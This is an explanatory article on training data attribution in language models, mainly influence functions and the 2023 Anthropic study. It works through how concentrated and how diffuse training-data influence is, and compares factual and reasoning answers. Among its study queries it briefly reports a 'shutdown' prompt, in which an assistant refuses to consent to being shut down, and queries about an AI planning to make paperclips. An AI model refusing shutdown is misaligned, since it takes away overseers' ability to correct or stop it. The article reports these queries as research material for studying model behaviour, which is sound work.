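# How training data influence can be both concentrated and diffuse in language models

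## What influence means and two ways to measure its spread

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that it gives that text a higher probability. Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that tries to identify which parts of the training text made a given output of the trained model likely.

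When a chatbot gives a good answer, the model may have copied it from a few texts or assembled it from many. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) describe the first possibility as regurgitating or splicing together passages from the training set, and the second as combining stored knowledge in creative ways. In *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, a talk on the same work, Grosse (2023) recalled that the team did not know whether a few examples would dominate, which would look like memorization, or whether every example would contribute a little.

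Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), the company's plain-language summary, reports that a small fraction of the training data makes up most of the influence, yet the influence of any particular sequence is much smaller than the information in a typical sentence. Both can hold because the first finding concerns shares of the total influence and the second concerns the size of each sequence's influence, a distinction that takes a few definitions to explain.

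### Sequences, queries and nats

A training sequence is a piece of training text that the model processes as one unit. Grosse and colleagues used sequences of 512 tokens, so a long article is split into several sequences. A query is a prompt together with a completion, such as the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington". Attribution concerns the probability of the completion given the prompt, not the probability of the prompt itself.

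The probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. This product shrinks very fast with length, so researchers use its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a completion has 30 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one in ten, its log-probability is about −69 nats. The completion's information content is the same number without the minus sign, about 69 nats.

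Adding 1 nat to the log-probability multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72. Adding 0.1 nats raises it by about 10.5 percent. For smaller amounts, the percentage increase is about 100 times the number of nats, so adding 0.01 nats raises the probability by about 1 percent.

### One more copy

The influence of a training sequence is the estimated change in a completion's log-probability if one more copy of that sequence were in the training set. It can be positive or negative. The obvious way to find it is to change the training set, retrain the model and compare the results. Researchers usually describe removing a sequence rather than adding one, and call this leave-one-out retraining.

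Measuring each example's influence by retraining a language model without it is infeasible. For a training set of n examples, this requires training n + 1 models, according to Hammoudeh and Lowd's (2022) survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. That count assumes that training is deterministic. In practice, two models trained on the same data differ because their random starting parameters and data order differ, and this training noise can hide the effect of a single example. Estimating one example's effect with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² models, so ten times the precision requires a hundred times as much training.

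The survey credits Feldman and Zhang with a variant that takes less compute. They trained a few thousand image classifiers on random subsets of the data and, for each example, compared the models that had seen it with the models that had not. This requires far fewer training runs than one per example, but still too many for a large language model. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) raises the more basic objection that one missing example out of billions is unlikely to cause any statistically significant change in the model, so estimating the importance of a single training point may not always be meaningful.

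### The influence-function formula

An influence function avoids retraining by computing a slope. The technique comes from robust statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. In a training set of N sequences, each sequence has weight 1/N in the average training loss. The loss on a sequence is its negative log-probability, so better predictions mean lower loss. We add a copy of one sequence with a weight ε that varies from 0, where the training set is unchanged, to 1/N, where it holds one full extra copy.

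As ε grows, the parameters that minimize the loss move. The influence function takes the rate of this movement at ε = 0 and extends it in a straight line to 1/N. The chain rule of calculus then turns the movement of the parameters into a change in the completion's log-probability. As Grosse and colleagues derive it, the result is

$$\text{influence of } z \;\approx\; -\frac{1}{N}\;\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

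Here z is the training sequence, θ stands for the model's parameters, f is the log-probability of the completion given the prompt, L is the loss on the training sequence, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss.

The rightmost term, ∇L(z, θ), is the training gradient. It gives how the loss on the sequence would respond to a small change in each parameter, and therefore the direction in which an extra copy of the sequence pulls the parameters. If the model already predicts the sequence almost perfectly, this gradient is close to zero and an extra copy has almost no pull.

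The inverse Hessian determines how far the pull moves the parameters. They shift only slightly in directions where the average loss rises steeply, because moving further would worsen the model's predictions on the rest of the training set. The same pull moves them much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The query gradient, ∇f(θ), then converts the shift into the change in the completion's log-probability. A sequence can pull hard on the parameters and still have no influence on a query if it moves only parameters that do not affect that completion.

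The formula has a minus sign because f is a log-probability and L is a loss. If the extra training sequence were the query itself, and its loss counted only the completion, the two gradients would be exact opposites and the minus sign would make the influence positive, as it should be. The factor 1/N is the weight of one copy. Doubling the corpus would halve the influence of each copy if the gradients and curvature stayed much the same. Individual influences are therefore small partly because the model trains on so much text. Removing a copy means setting ε to −1/N, which gives the same number with its sign reversed.

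The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the largest that Grosse and colleagues studied, that makes about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many to compute the inverse exactly, so they approximate it. They multiply the query gradient by the approximate inverse first, which they need to do only once per query. Each training sequence then requires its own gradient and a simple product. Taking the gradient of every sequence in the corpus would still take as much computation as training the model, so they score a sample. The formula also assumes that training ended at a unique minimum of the loss. Developers don't train language models that way, but how accurate the estimates are is a separate question.

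### Shares and sizes

Suppose we know the influence of every training sequence on a query. Concentration is a relative measure, the percentage of total positive influence that comes from the top-ranked sequences. Diffuseness is how small each sequence's influence is compared with the information in the completion. It is an absolute measure, which requires influence to be expressed in nats.

Suppose one million training sequences have a positive influence on a query, and their influences sum to 60 nats. The top 1 percent (10,000 sequences) hold 40 percent of the total, or 24 nats. That averages 0.0024 nats each, so one more copy of such a sequence would raise the probability of the completion by about 0.24 percent. The other 990,000 sequences share 36 nats, an average of about 0.000036 each. Influence is concentrated in the top group, whose sequences are on average about 66 times as influential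 as the rest, but it is also diffuse, because even one of those sequences does almost nothing by itself.

Changing the invented numbers shows how loosely the two measures hang together.

| Invented case | Total positive influence | Share of the top 1% | Average influence in the top 1% | Rise in probability from one more copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 sequences | 60 nats | 40% | 0.0024 nats | 0.24% |
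| 1,000 sequences | 60 nats | 40% | 2.4 nats | about elevenfold |
| 1,000,000 sequences, all equal | 60 nats | 1% | 0.00006 nats | 0.006% |

With a thousand sequences instead of a million, the top 1 percent still account for 40 percent of the influence, and each is still, on average, 66 times as influential as an average sequence in the rest. But now only ten texts account for the 24 nats, and "the model copied this from a few texts" begins to look like a fair description. The concentration figure is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. An average can also mislead, since one of the 10,000 top sequences in the original case might account for 20 of the 24 nats. Ruling that out requires looking at the largest individual influences.

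The original case also illustrates the problem with retraining. Suppose training noise gives the log-probability of this completion a standard deviation of 0.05 nats across runs (again an invented figure). Estimating an effect of 0.0024 nats with a standard error half that size would require training about 3,500 models with the extra copy and 3,500 without it, and this would measure the influence of only one sequence on one query.

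Some implementations discard the absolute scale. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), which tests influence functions on small models, rescales the gradients to unit length so that a few sequences with very large gradients do not dominate the scores. The scores then measure how well two directions match. They can still rank sequences for a query, but they are no longer in nats and cannot be used to judge whether one sequence's influence is large or small relative to the completion.

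### Why the influences need not add up

Influence functions do not divide up a fixed total, so the 60 nats in the invented case are not an amount required for the completion, broken down by source.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces a different method that does have this property in its idealized form. The method follows the whole course of training and credits each training example with the drop in the query's loss at the steps that used it. If every step uses one example, the credits sum exactly to the total drop in the query's loss over training.

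An influence function measures slopes only at the end of training, and no such identity holds. The formula assumes an ideal case in which training has reached an exact minimum of the average loss. At that minimum, the gradients of all the training sequences sum to zero, since otherwise some small change in the parameters would lower the loss further. Each influence is one of these gradients multiplied by a fixed vector, so the influences also sum to zero, whatever the completion's log-probability. For example, 60 nats of positive influence would be offset by 60 nats of negative influence.

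So the total in a concentration figure counts only positive influence. Grosse and colleagues call this a very crude measure. Many sequences may raise or lower the probability more or less at random, with effects that largely cancel, and discarding the negative effects makes that part of the distribution look more influential than it is. The researchers suspect that their figures therefore understate the concentration, and they know of no good way to correct them.

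### Removing many sequences at once

The group effect is the change that follows when someone removes or adds many training sequences together. Neither concentration nor diffuseness determines it. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) define the exact effect of a removal as the value of the chosen output after retraining without the group, minus its value before. The standard estimate adds up the influences of the group's members. They point out that this estimate is a sum because it uses a linear approximation, and that the effects of real retraining need not add up this way.

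Influence estimates can be wrong for groups of repeated text. Suppose ten sequences state the same fact in the same words, and the log-probability of a completion grows with the natural logarithm of the number of copies. The slope at ten copies is 0.1 nats per copy, so an influence function assigns 0.1 nats to each copy and 0.9 nats to nine. If a developer adds nine copies, the real gain is only about 0.64 nats, because the later copies mostly repeat what the model has already learned. If the developer instead removes nine of the original ten, the real loss is about 2.3 nats, far more than the estimate, because each copy's influence was small only while the others were present.

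This explains two statements in the literature that look contradictory. Heo and colleagues warn that summing the scores of near-duplicates overestimates the effect of adding them, while Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the influence of a related group is often larger than the sum of its members' individual influences. Pruthi and colleagues give a simple example of removal, in which deleting one of several copies probably has no effect even though the copies together are influential.

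Summing the scores of the top 10,000 of the million sequences predicts that removing them would lower the completion's log-probability by 24 nats, dividing its probability by about 26 billion. The actual drop depends on how much the removed sequences overlap and on what the model can still learn from the remaining 990,000. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compared summed predictions with actual effects for many kinds of groups in real datasets. The two correlated surprisingly well, even when the predictions were far off in size, but the paper's theoretical analysis doesn't guarantee that the correlation holds in general. Summed scores may therefore rank groups by influence fairly well while poorly estimating how much removing a group would change the output.

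## The 2023 study that reported both findings

A 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, reported both that training data influence is concentrated and that it is diffuse. The study was the first to apply influence functions to language models with 810 million parameters or more.

### Models, queries and scans

The team studied four research models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They computed every score on the pretrained versions, which had learned to predict text from a very large general corpus but had not yet been fine-tuned into assistants.

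Many of the queries came from conversations with a fine-tuned assistant, which ran on a larger model than any of the four models studied. In the query named "shutdown", a user announces that an experiment is over and asks the assistant to consent to being shut down. The completion is a 58-word refusal. Because the four models had no fine-tuning, Grosse and colleagues take their results to show how such a response entered the model's initial repertoire, not why the assistant gave it instead of another. They are also unsure how far the results apply to the larger model that produced the refusal. Other queries involve solving a maths problem, writing code, translating a passage or completing a factual sentence.

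The scores cover only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters, and omit any influence that passes through the other layers.

The team searched for influential sequences in two ways. The first was a keyword search called TF-IDF, which ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It supplied 10,000 candidates per query, but it favours sequences with similar wording and misses those related only in theme. The second was a scan of unfiltered sequences. A training gradient does not depend on the query, so the team could compute it once for dozens of queries.

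In his talk, Grosse said the team considered a scan long enough if its best sequences were at least as influential as the best ones from the keyword search. To work out the necessary length from a shorter scan, they fitted a curve to the scores to estimate how rare highly influential sequences are. For most queries, the curve implied that about 5 million unfiltered sequences would include ten as influential as the keyword search's top ten. They scanned at least 10 million for the rest of their experiments. At 512 tokens each, 5 million sequences contain about 2.6 billion tokens, a small part of a pretraining corpus.

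### A power law in the top 500 scores

To analyze concentration, Grosse and colleagues took eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model and kept the top 0.01 percent of scores from a scan of over 5 million sequences, or about 500 scores per query. They fitted several distributions to these scores, including the power law, exponential, Weibull and Gumbel distributions. The power law fit best for most queries.

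Under a power law, the fraction of sequences with influence above x is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-a}$$

where x_min is the lowest score the law covers and a is a constant, the survival exponent. If a is 1.28, doubling x cuts the number of sequences above it by a factor of about 2.4. The factor is the same wherever we start, so there are about 2.4 times as many sequences above 0.02 nats as above 0.04, and about 2.4 times as many above 0.1 as above 0.2. In an exponential distribution, each further doubling removes a larger proportion of what is left, and very large values soon become practically impossible. A power law leaves them rare but possible. On a graph with logarithmic axes it appears as a straight line.

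An apparently straight line is weak evidence of a power law, because other distributions can look much the same over a limited range. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman therefore proposed a test in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), and Grosse and colleagues applied it. The test draws artificial samples from the fitted power law and measures how far each lies from the curve. The p-value is the fraction of these samples that lie further away than the real data, and researchers reject the power law if it is 0.1 or less. Two of the eight queries, "objective" and "water", clearly failed with p-values of 0.01. Another had a p-value of 0.10, on the threshold, and the remaining five ranged from 0.43 to 0.92.

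Clauset and colleagues write that passing the test shows at most that the observations are consistent with a power law. They recommend comparing it with other distributions, including two that Grosse and colleagues did not try. One is the log-normal, and the other is a power law with a cutoff, which follows the straight line for a while and then drops quickly. Both can resemble a power law among the observed scores but predict far fewer very large ones, so the fit is least informative about sequences more influential than any in the scan.

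### Two conventions for the exponent

Grosse and colleagues give exponents for three queries: 2.1 for "paperclips_large" (one of two queries about an AI that plans to produce paperclips), 2.28 for "shutdown" and 2.57 for "water". The meaning of these exponents depends on which convention the paper uses, and the paper is inconsistent about this.

An exponent can describe either the survival function or the density. The survival function is the fraction of sequences with influence above x, as in the formula above. The density describes how common scores are in a narrow band around x. It is the slope of the survival function with the sign reversed, and the slope of x raised to the power −a is proportional to x raised to the power −(a + 1). The density exponent, usually written α, is therefore one larger than the survival exponent:

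$$p(x) \propto x^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = a + 1$$

The distribution function printed in the paper uses α as the survival exponent, which would make a equal to 2.1, 2.28 and 2.57 for the three queries. But the paper also states that the nth moment of the distribution (the average of x raised to the power n) is infinite when α is less than n + 1, and that the standard deviation, which requires the second moment, is infinite for all three queries.

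Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that the mth moment of a power law is finite only if m is less than α − 1, where α is the density exponent. If α is 2.1, then α − 1 is 1.1 and the second moment is infinite, as Grosse and colleagues write. If 2.1 were the survival exponent, the density exponent would be 3.1 and the second moment would be finite. Their remarks on moments therefore fit only the density convention, which Clauset and colleagues also use. The survival exponents are then 1.10, 1.28 and 1.57, and the printed function appears to contain a slip.

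A power law can have an infinite standard deviation even though every sequence's influence is finite. Any real scan has a finite standard deviation, but under such a power law it tends to grow as the scan gets longer, because it depends mainly on the few largest scores. A second scan of the same length could give a very different value.

### From the exponent to the top 1 percent

The survival exponent determines how concentrated a pure power law is. The fraction of sequences above x is (x/x_min) to the power −a. Integrating the density gives the share of the total influence that these sequences hold, which is (x/x_min) to the power 1 − a, as long as a is greater than 1. Eliminating x from the two expressions gives the share W held by the top fraction p:

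$$W = p^{\,1 - 1/a}$$

Newman derives the same formula in terms of α and applies it to wealth. The richest Americans' fortunes have an exponent of about 2.09, almost the same as that of "paperclips_large", so by the formula the richest 20 percent hold about 86 percent of the wealth. The populations of US cities have an exponent of 2.30, close to that of "shutdown", and the largest 10 percent of cities house about 60 percent of the people.

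For the three queries, the formula gives these shares:

| Query | Density exponent α | Survival exponent a | p-value of the fit | Top 1% share, by the formula | Top 1% share, typical sample of 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| paperclips_large | 2.10 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 66% | 55% |
| shutdown | 2.28 | 1.28 | 0.92 | 37% | 35% |
| water | 2.57 | 1.57 | 0.01 | 19% | 19% |

The convention matters a great deal here. If the printed function were right, the shares would be only about 9, 8 and 6 percent.

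The last column is lower for "paperclips_large" because the formula describes an unlimited population, in which a few sequences are more influential than any that a sample of 5 million is likely to contain. When the survival exponent is close to 1, these missing sequences account for a noticeable part of the total, and the share is also very sensitive to the exponent. According to Clauset and colleagues, the standard error of a fitted exponent is about (α − 1)/√n, where n is the number of values in the fit. With 500 scores and α at 2.1, that is about 0.05. Lowering α by this amount raises the formula's share from 66 percent to about 80 percent, and raising α by the same amount reduces the share to about 55 percent.

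These percentages are only illustrative, because the fits cover the top 500 of more than 5 million scores and the other 99.99 percent may not follow the same curve. Newman notes that few real distributions follow a power law over their entire range, and that it usually fails for the smaller values. The row for "water" is even less reliable, because that query is one of the two that failed the test.

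### The measured shares

Grosse and colleagues also measured concentration without fitting a curve. On the 22-billion-parameter model, they ranked the scanned sequences for each query and added up the positive scores. The top 1 percent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

In a scan of 5 million sequences, the top 1 percent is 50,000, a hundred times as many as the power-law fits covered. The measured shares therefore don't depend on whether the extreme tail follows a power law. They are similar to the shares in the table but don't confirm them, because they come from a different model.

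If the 1 percent refers to sequences with positive influence, a sequence in the top group is on average about 14 times as influential as one of the others when the group accounts for 12 percent of the total influence, and about 107 times as influential when it accounts for 52 percent. If "most" in Anthropic's summary means more than half of the influence, the top 1 percent accounts for most of it only at the upper end of this range. For other queries, reaching more than half takes a larger fraction of the data.

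### What happens to the negative scores

These shares leave out negative scores. Grosse and colleagues suspect that this understates the concentration, because random positive influence counts toward the total while the negative influence that would offset it does not.

In the invented case with 60 nats of positive influence, the top 10,000 sequences accounted for 24 nats, or 40 percent, and the other 990,000 accounted for 36. If 30 of those 36 nats were noise, cancelled by equally irrelevant sequences with negative scores, only 6 nats of real influence would remain in the lower group. The top 10,000 sequences would then account for 24 of 30 nats, or 80 percent.

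Making this correction on real data would require knowing which of the small scores are noise. The error could also go in the opposite direction from the example, because the measured share is too large if the method gives some irrelevant sequences very high scores. The range of 12 to 52 percent therefore describes how the positive estimates are distributed, and real influence could be more or less concentrated than that.

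### The size of a single influence

The evidence for diffuseness comes from the same eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model. Influences above 0.1 nats are rare, and none of the eight queries has a sequence with an influence above 1.

Grosse and colleagues compare these values with the completion's information content, which they describe as much larger than 1 nat. The refusal in the "shutdown" query has 58 words, or perhaps 65 tokens. Even if the model gave each token a probability of one half, which is generous for free-flowing prose, the completion would carry about 45 nats. An influence of 0.1 nats is about 1/450 of that. They conclude that the model learned such completions from many training examples collectively.

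The comparison is much less reliable for short, predictable completions. If a model already gives "George Washington" a probability of one half after a prompt about the first president, the completion has an information content of only 0.69 nats. An influence of 0.1 nats would be about a seventh of that, and a real effect of 1 nat would be impossible because it would push the probability above 1. The statement that no influence exceeds 1 nat therefore adds almost no information about a two-word answer like this, although it is informative for a paragraph.

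The published examples also show that scores vary with the size of the model. For four queries, the paper prints the scores of influential sequences on both the smallest and the largest model:

| Query | Example on the 810-million model | Example on the 52-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| trade (an AI rejects a deal between its modules) | 0.681 nats | 0.126 nats |
| paperclips (a plan to make many paperclips) | 0.910 nats | 0.075 nats |
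| superintelligent (an AI states its goals) | 0.229 nats | 0.088 nats |
| math_clips (a school maths problem) | 1.089 nats | 0.083 nats |

On the smallest model, one training sequence has an influence score above 1 nat, enough to almost triple the completion's probability, but it mostly repeats the tokens "rlca" and "add", which have nothing to do with the problem. The paperclips example on the same model is little more than the word "paper" repeated. On the largest model, the examples are relevant to their queries and their scores are several times smaller. The diffuse pattern is therefore clearer in the large model than in the small one, where some of the highest-scoring text could hardly have taught the model the answer.

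The top-ranked texts also suggest that the large model was not copying. For "shutdown", the top result on the 52-billion-parameter model was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal talks with the crew member who is about to leave it. The second was a story about a man close to death in a desert. Neither contains the assistant's refusal or anything close to it. Apart from famous quotations and other passages chosen to test memorization, the team found no clear case of a model copying a sentence from its training data, and no case of a single sequence dominating the influence.

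### How the researchers reconcile the two findings

Anthropic described the answer as "in between" a handful of dominant texts and an even spread over millions. Grosse put it similarly in his talk, calling the distribution very sparse but adding that a fairly large number of documents, in absolute terms, contribute significant influence.

Under a pure power law, the influence of the sequence at rank r is roughly proportional to r to the power −1/a. With the exponent for "shutdown", the tenth sequence has about a sixth of the influence of the first, the hundredth about 1/37, and the five-hundredth about 1/128. The scores fall quickly, but they don't suddenly become negligible at any rank. The first sequence would hold about 7 percent of the combined influence of the top 500, compared with about 11 percent for "paperclips_large" and about 4 percent for "water". Deleting the first sequence would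 leave most of the influence in place, even within the top 500.

But the power law alone cannot explain how both findings hold, because its exponent determines only how influence is shared among training examples, not how large the scores are. The claim that influence is diffuse depends on the measured size of the scores and on the assumption that the scan did not miss any that were much larger.

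### Extending the tail to the full corpus

The scan of 5 million sequences is only a sample, and the largest value in a sample from a power law tends to grow with sample size. Newman shows that the expected largest of n values grows in proportion to n^(1/(α − 1)), which is n^(1/a). If the full corpus had 100 times as many sequences as the scan (500 million, or about 256 billion tokens) and the tail continued unchanged, the largest influence in the corpus would be 100^(1/a) times the largest in the scan.

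That factor is about 37 for "shutdown", where a is 1.28, about 66 for "paperclips_large", and about 19 for "water". These match the percentages in the table of exponents because the share formula with p = 1/100 gives this factor divided by 100.

So if the largest score in the scan for "shutdown" were 0.1 nats, the largest in the corpus would be about 3.7 nats, enough to multiply the probability of the refusal by about 39. Even a maximum of 0.03 nats in the scan would imply a sequence scoring just over 1 nat in the corpus. The corpus could therefore contain sequences that score above 1 nat, even though none in the scan did.

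With the same exponent and a scanned maximum of 0.1 nats, about a hundred sequences in the corpus would have an influence above 0.1 nats, and only about five would be above 1 nat. The largest, at 3.7 nats, would supply about 8 percent of the 45 nats in the refusal, which is a lot for one text among 500 million but far from the whole answer. The extrapolation casts doubt on the exact ceiling of 1 nat and, to a lesser extent, on the broader claim that no handful of texts accounts for the completion.

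The extrapolation may also be wrong, since it assumes that a curve fitted to 500 scores continues far beyond the largest of them. The probability of the completion cannot rise above 1, so an extra copy of a sequence cannot add more nats than the completion contains. The influence function is a linear estimate and has no such limit, but the effects it is meant to estimate must stop following the power law somewhere. Newman gives the sizes of forest fires as an example of a distribution that could follow a power law and then fall away. If influences do the same just beyond the scanned range, the largest in the corpus might be only a little above the largest in the scan.

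The keyword search offers some evidence on this point. It selected candidates by their wording rather than by chance, but for most queries its ten most influential sequences were no more influential than the top ten the team expected from about 5 million unfiltered sequences. If the corpus held many texts that closely matched a completion and had enormous influence, the search would probably have found some of them, and the team would have needed to scan far more unfiltered sequences to match their influence. This reasoning doesn't cover texts that share few words with the query, which include many of the most influential texts for the largest model.

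Grosse and colleagues list the partial search as a limitation and write that they likely "missed some sequences even more influential than the ones shown". Finding out how much more influential any missed sequences are would require scanning the whole corpus or a much larger part of it.

### Measurements on other models

Two later studies looked at how influence is distributed in other models. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) studied models from the company Cohere. They also fitted power laws to the top 500 results for each query, but ranked documents instead of fixed 512-token sequences. In their 35-billion-parameter model, the top 5 percent of the documents accounted for about 20 percent of the positive influence.

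This figure uses a different cutoff from the one in the 2023 study, but the two can be roughly compared. If the top 5 percent hold 20 percent, the top 1 percent must hold between 4 and 20 percent. That overlaps only with the lower part of the 2023 study's range of 12 to 52 percent, so influence in the Cohere model seems to have been less concentrated than for many of the 2023 queries. The choice of queries and documents could explain part of the difference. Ruis and colleagues also raise the same problem with negative scores. They included the calculation for completeness but were not sure it was sensible at all, since negative influence might cancel a large part of the positive total.

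*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) measures the influence of training data on a part of the model instead of on a completion. It studies induction heads, which are components that continue repeated patterns, in four small models from the Pythia family with 14 million to 160 million parameters. If the text has already contained A followed by B, an induction head makes B more likely the next time A appears. The researchers calculated how much each training sample contributed to the development of these heads, using every sample from the period of training in which the heads emerge. They therefore could not miss an influential sample from that period, as they could have with a partial scan.

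The positive scores again followed a power law, and the top 10 percent of the samples held up to 50 percent of the total influence. Under a pure power law, the top 1 percent's share is the square of the top 10 percent's share, so 50 percent for the top 10 percent would correspond to about 25 percent for the top 1 percent, well within the 2023 range. The scores can't show how diffuse influence is in nats, because they measure the behaviour of a head and not the log-probability of a completion.

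Chen and colleagues did, however, test training without much of the data. The induction heads still developed when the researchers randomly blocked 95 percent of the samples during part of this period from affecting the model. When they instead blocked the most influential samples, up to 10 percent of the total, the heads developed later or more weakly at first, but eventually reached a similar strength. The researchers think this is because training signal accumulates steadily across the data, and the influential samples mainly change how fast the heads form.

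## Factual answers compared with reasoning answers

In the 2023 study, concentration varied widely from one query to another. Ruis and colleagues designed the experiments in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* to compare questions that require recalling a fact with questions that require working something out. In a blog post about the work (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024), Ruis recalls that she began the project expecting to find that models answer simple maths problems by retrieving steps they have seen before.

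### Queries and documents

The team studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, both trained on the same data. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as one about the name and height of the world's tallest mountain, and chose the questions so that the model answered half correctly and half wrongly.

Each model also received 40 reasoning queries. For both models, 20 of these involved calculating the slope of a line through two points. The other 20 were two-step arithmetic problems for the 7-billion-parameter model and linear equations for the 35-billion-parameter model. The team used only tasks that a model solved at least 80 percent of the time. The completions include the written steps, so the answer to (7 − 4) * 7 contains "7 - 4 = 3" before it reaches 21. Each model also received 20 control queries that resemble the reasoning queries but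 contain their own answers, such as a question about the slope of a line that has already stated the slope.

The researchers sampled six random documents from every pretraining batch, for a total of 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens. Each document is a 512-token passage, the same length as the sequences in the 2023 study. The researchers computed the documents' gradients on the base models but the queries' gradients on fine-tuned versions, which follow instructions better. The scores therefore don't account for what the models learned from the fine-tuning data.

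### Dividing by the nats in the completion

An influence score adds up a document's effects on every token of a completion, so longer completions tend to have larger scores. Suppose one extra document adds 0.02 nats to a factual answer that carries 4 nats of information, and another adds 0.04 nats to a worked solution that carries 40. The second document's raw score is twice as large, but it supplies only 0.1 percent of the information in its completion, compared with 0.5 percent for the first.

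Ruis and colleagues divide each document's influence score by the information content of the completion, in nats. The resulting gain in log-probability per nat is smaller when influence is more diffuse. Dividing doesn't change how concentrated the influence is, because all the scores for a query are divided by the same number, so every document keeps its rank and its share.

Dividing the scores by information content may not entirely remove the effect of length. If a document's effects on individual tokens were random, they would partly cancel, and their sum would grow only with the square root of the number of tokens, while information content grows roughly in proportion to that number. A completion nine times as long would then have raw scores three times as large but scores per nat only a third as large. Worked solutions are usually much longer than one-sentence factual answers, so length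 could account for some of the difference the researchers found.

### Smaller scores and steeper rankings

In both models, the total influence per nat was higher for most factual queries than for the reasoning queries at every point in the ranking, though a few factual queries scored lower. On average, then, a single document contributed less to a nat of reasoning than to a nat of factual recall.

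A document at a given rank could also be far more influential for one factual query than for another, whereas the reasoning queries had similar scores at the same rank. Ruis and colleagues infer that factual answers depend on more specific and rarer documents, so chance determines whether a random sample contains them.

Both differences were larger in the 35-billion-parameter model. On the 36 prompts the models shared, the larger model's 50,000 highest scores were on average 1.9 times the smaller model's for factual prompts and 1.3 times for reasoning prompts. Ruis and colleagues suggest that the larger model learns more from the same text, especially about facts. In the 2023 study's examples, by contrast, scores were much lower on the largest model, but those were a few raw scores, not scores per nat. The two Cohere models also relied on different documents, with an average correlation of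 only 0.02 between their scores for the same prompt.

The relative measure gives the opposite order. The team fitted a power law to each query's top 500 documents. On logarithmic axes, each power law is a straight line, and a steeper slope means that the highest-ranked documents have a larger share of the influence. The table gives the average slopes and, for a line with each slope, the ratio of the first document's influence to the 500th's.

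| Model and result | Reasoning slope | Factual slope | First against 500th, reasoning | First against 500th, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correct | −0.36 | −0.34 | 9.4 times | 8.3 times |
| 7B, incorrect | −0.33 | −0.34 | 7.8 times | 8.3 times |
| 35B, correct | −0.36 | −0.32 | 9.4 times | 7.3 times |
| 35B, incorrect | −0.38 | −0.34 | 10.6 times | 8.3 times |

For the 35-billion-parameter model, the reasoning slopes are steeper than the factual slopes whether or not the answer was correct. The difference is statistically significant at the 5 percent level for correct answers but only at the 10 percent level for incorrect ones. For the smaller model, the difference appears only among correct answers, again at the 10 percent level, and disappears when correct and incorrect answers are combined.

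These differences are small. In the notation of the previous section, the slope equals −1/a, which is about −0.78 for the 2023 query "shutdown". The slopes for both kinds of Cohere query are much flatter. If the fitted lines continued through the whole ranking, the top 5 percent of documents would hold about 15 percent of the positive influence at a slope of −0.36 and about 13 percent at −0.32. The measured share is higher, at about 20 percent, so the line through the top 500 does not describe the rest of the ranking. For the larger model, the measured shares also rise faster with rank for reasoning than for facts.

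Reasoning is therefore more diffuse by the absolute measure and, in the larger model, slightly more concentrated by the relative one. Suppose all the documents with positive influence on a factual answer add up to 2 nats per nat of completion, and the top 1 percent of them hold 10 percent. For a reasoning answer, let the total be 0.8 and the top 1 percent's share 12 percent. The top group then contributes 0.2 for the factual answer but only 0.096 for the reasoning answer, despite its larger share. (A total above 1 is possible because negative influences offset part of it.)

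The control queries also had much higher and more variable scores than the reasoning queries, even though they require no recall because each prompt contains its answer. High influence per nat is therefore not necessarily a sign of factual recall. Answer length may explain part of the difference, since several of the published control answers are only one short sentence.

### The documents at the top

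The researchers then searched the top 500 documents for the answers, using keyword searches and a larger Cohere model, and checked the matches by hand. For this search, they divided each document's score by the size of its gradient and ranked the documents again to filter out noise. These rankings therefore differ somewhat from the ones used to calculate the slopes.

Among the queries the smaller model answered correctly, the answer appeared in the top 500 for 55 percent of the factual queries and 7.4 percent of the reasoning queries. For the larger model, the corresponding figures were 30 percent and zero. Ruis and colleagues warn against comparing the 55 percent with the 30 percent. The two models shared only 16 factual questions, and the larger model's questions were more obscure, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened.

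A factual answer often appeared more than once among the top documents. For the question about the tallest mountain, the answer was in the documents ranked first, fourth, sixth and seventh. In total, the team found factual answers 30 times in the smaller model's top documents and 15 times in the larger model's.

The answers to the reasoning queries could have been missing from the sample, so the researchers also searched some of the documents outside the top 500. They found the answer to at least one step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries, and one complete answer spread over two documents that ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st out of 5 million. In the smaller model's rankings, 35 of the 73 documents found to contain a factual answer were in the top 0.02 percent, compared with 9 of the 43 found to contain the answer to a reasoning step. For the larger model, the figures were 15 of 17 and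 4 of 7. Documents that answered single steps could therefore rank highly, but the model did not seem to assemble its solutions from them.

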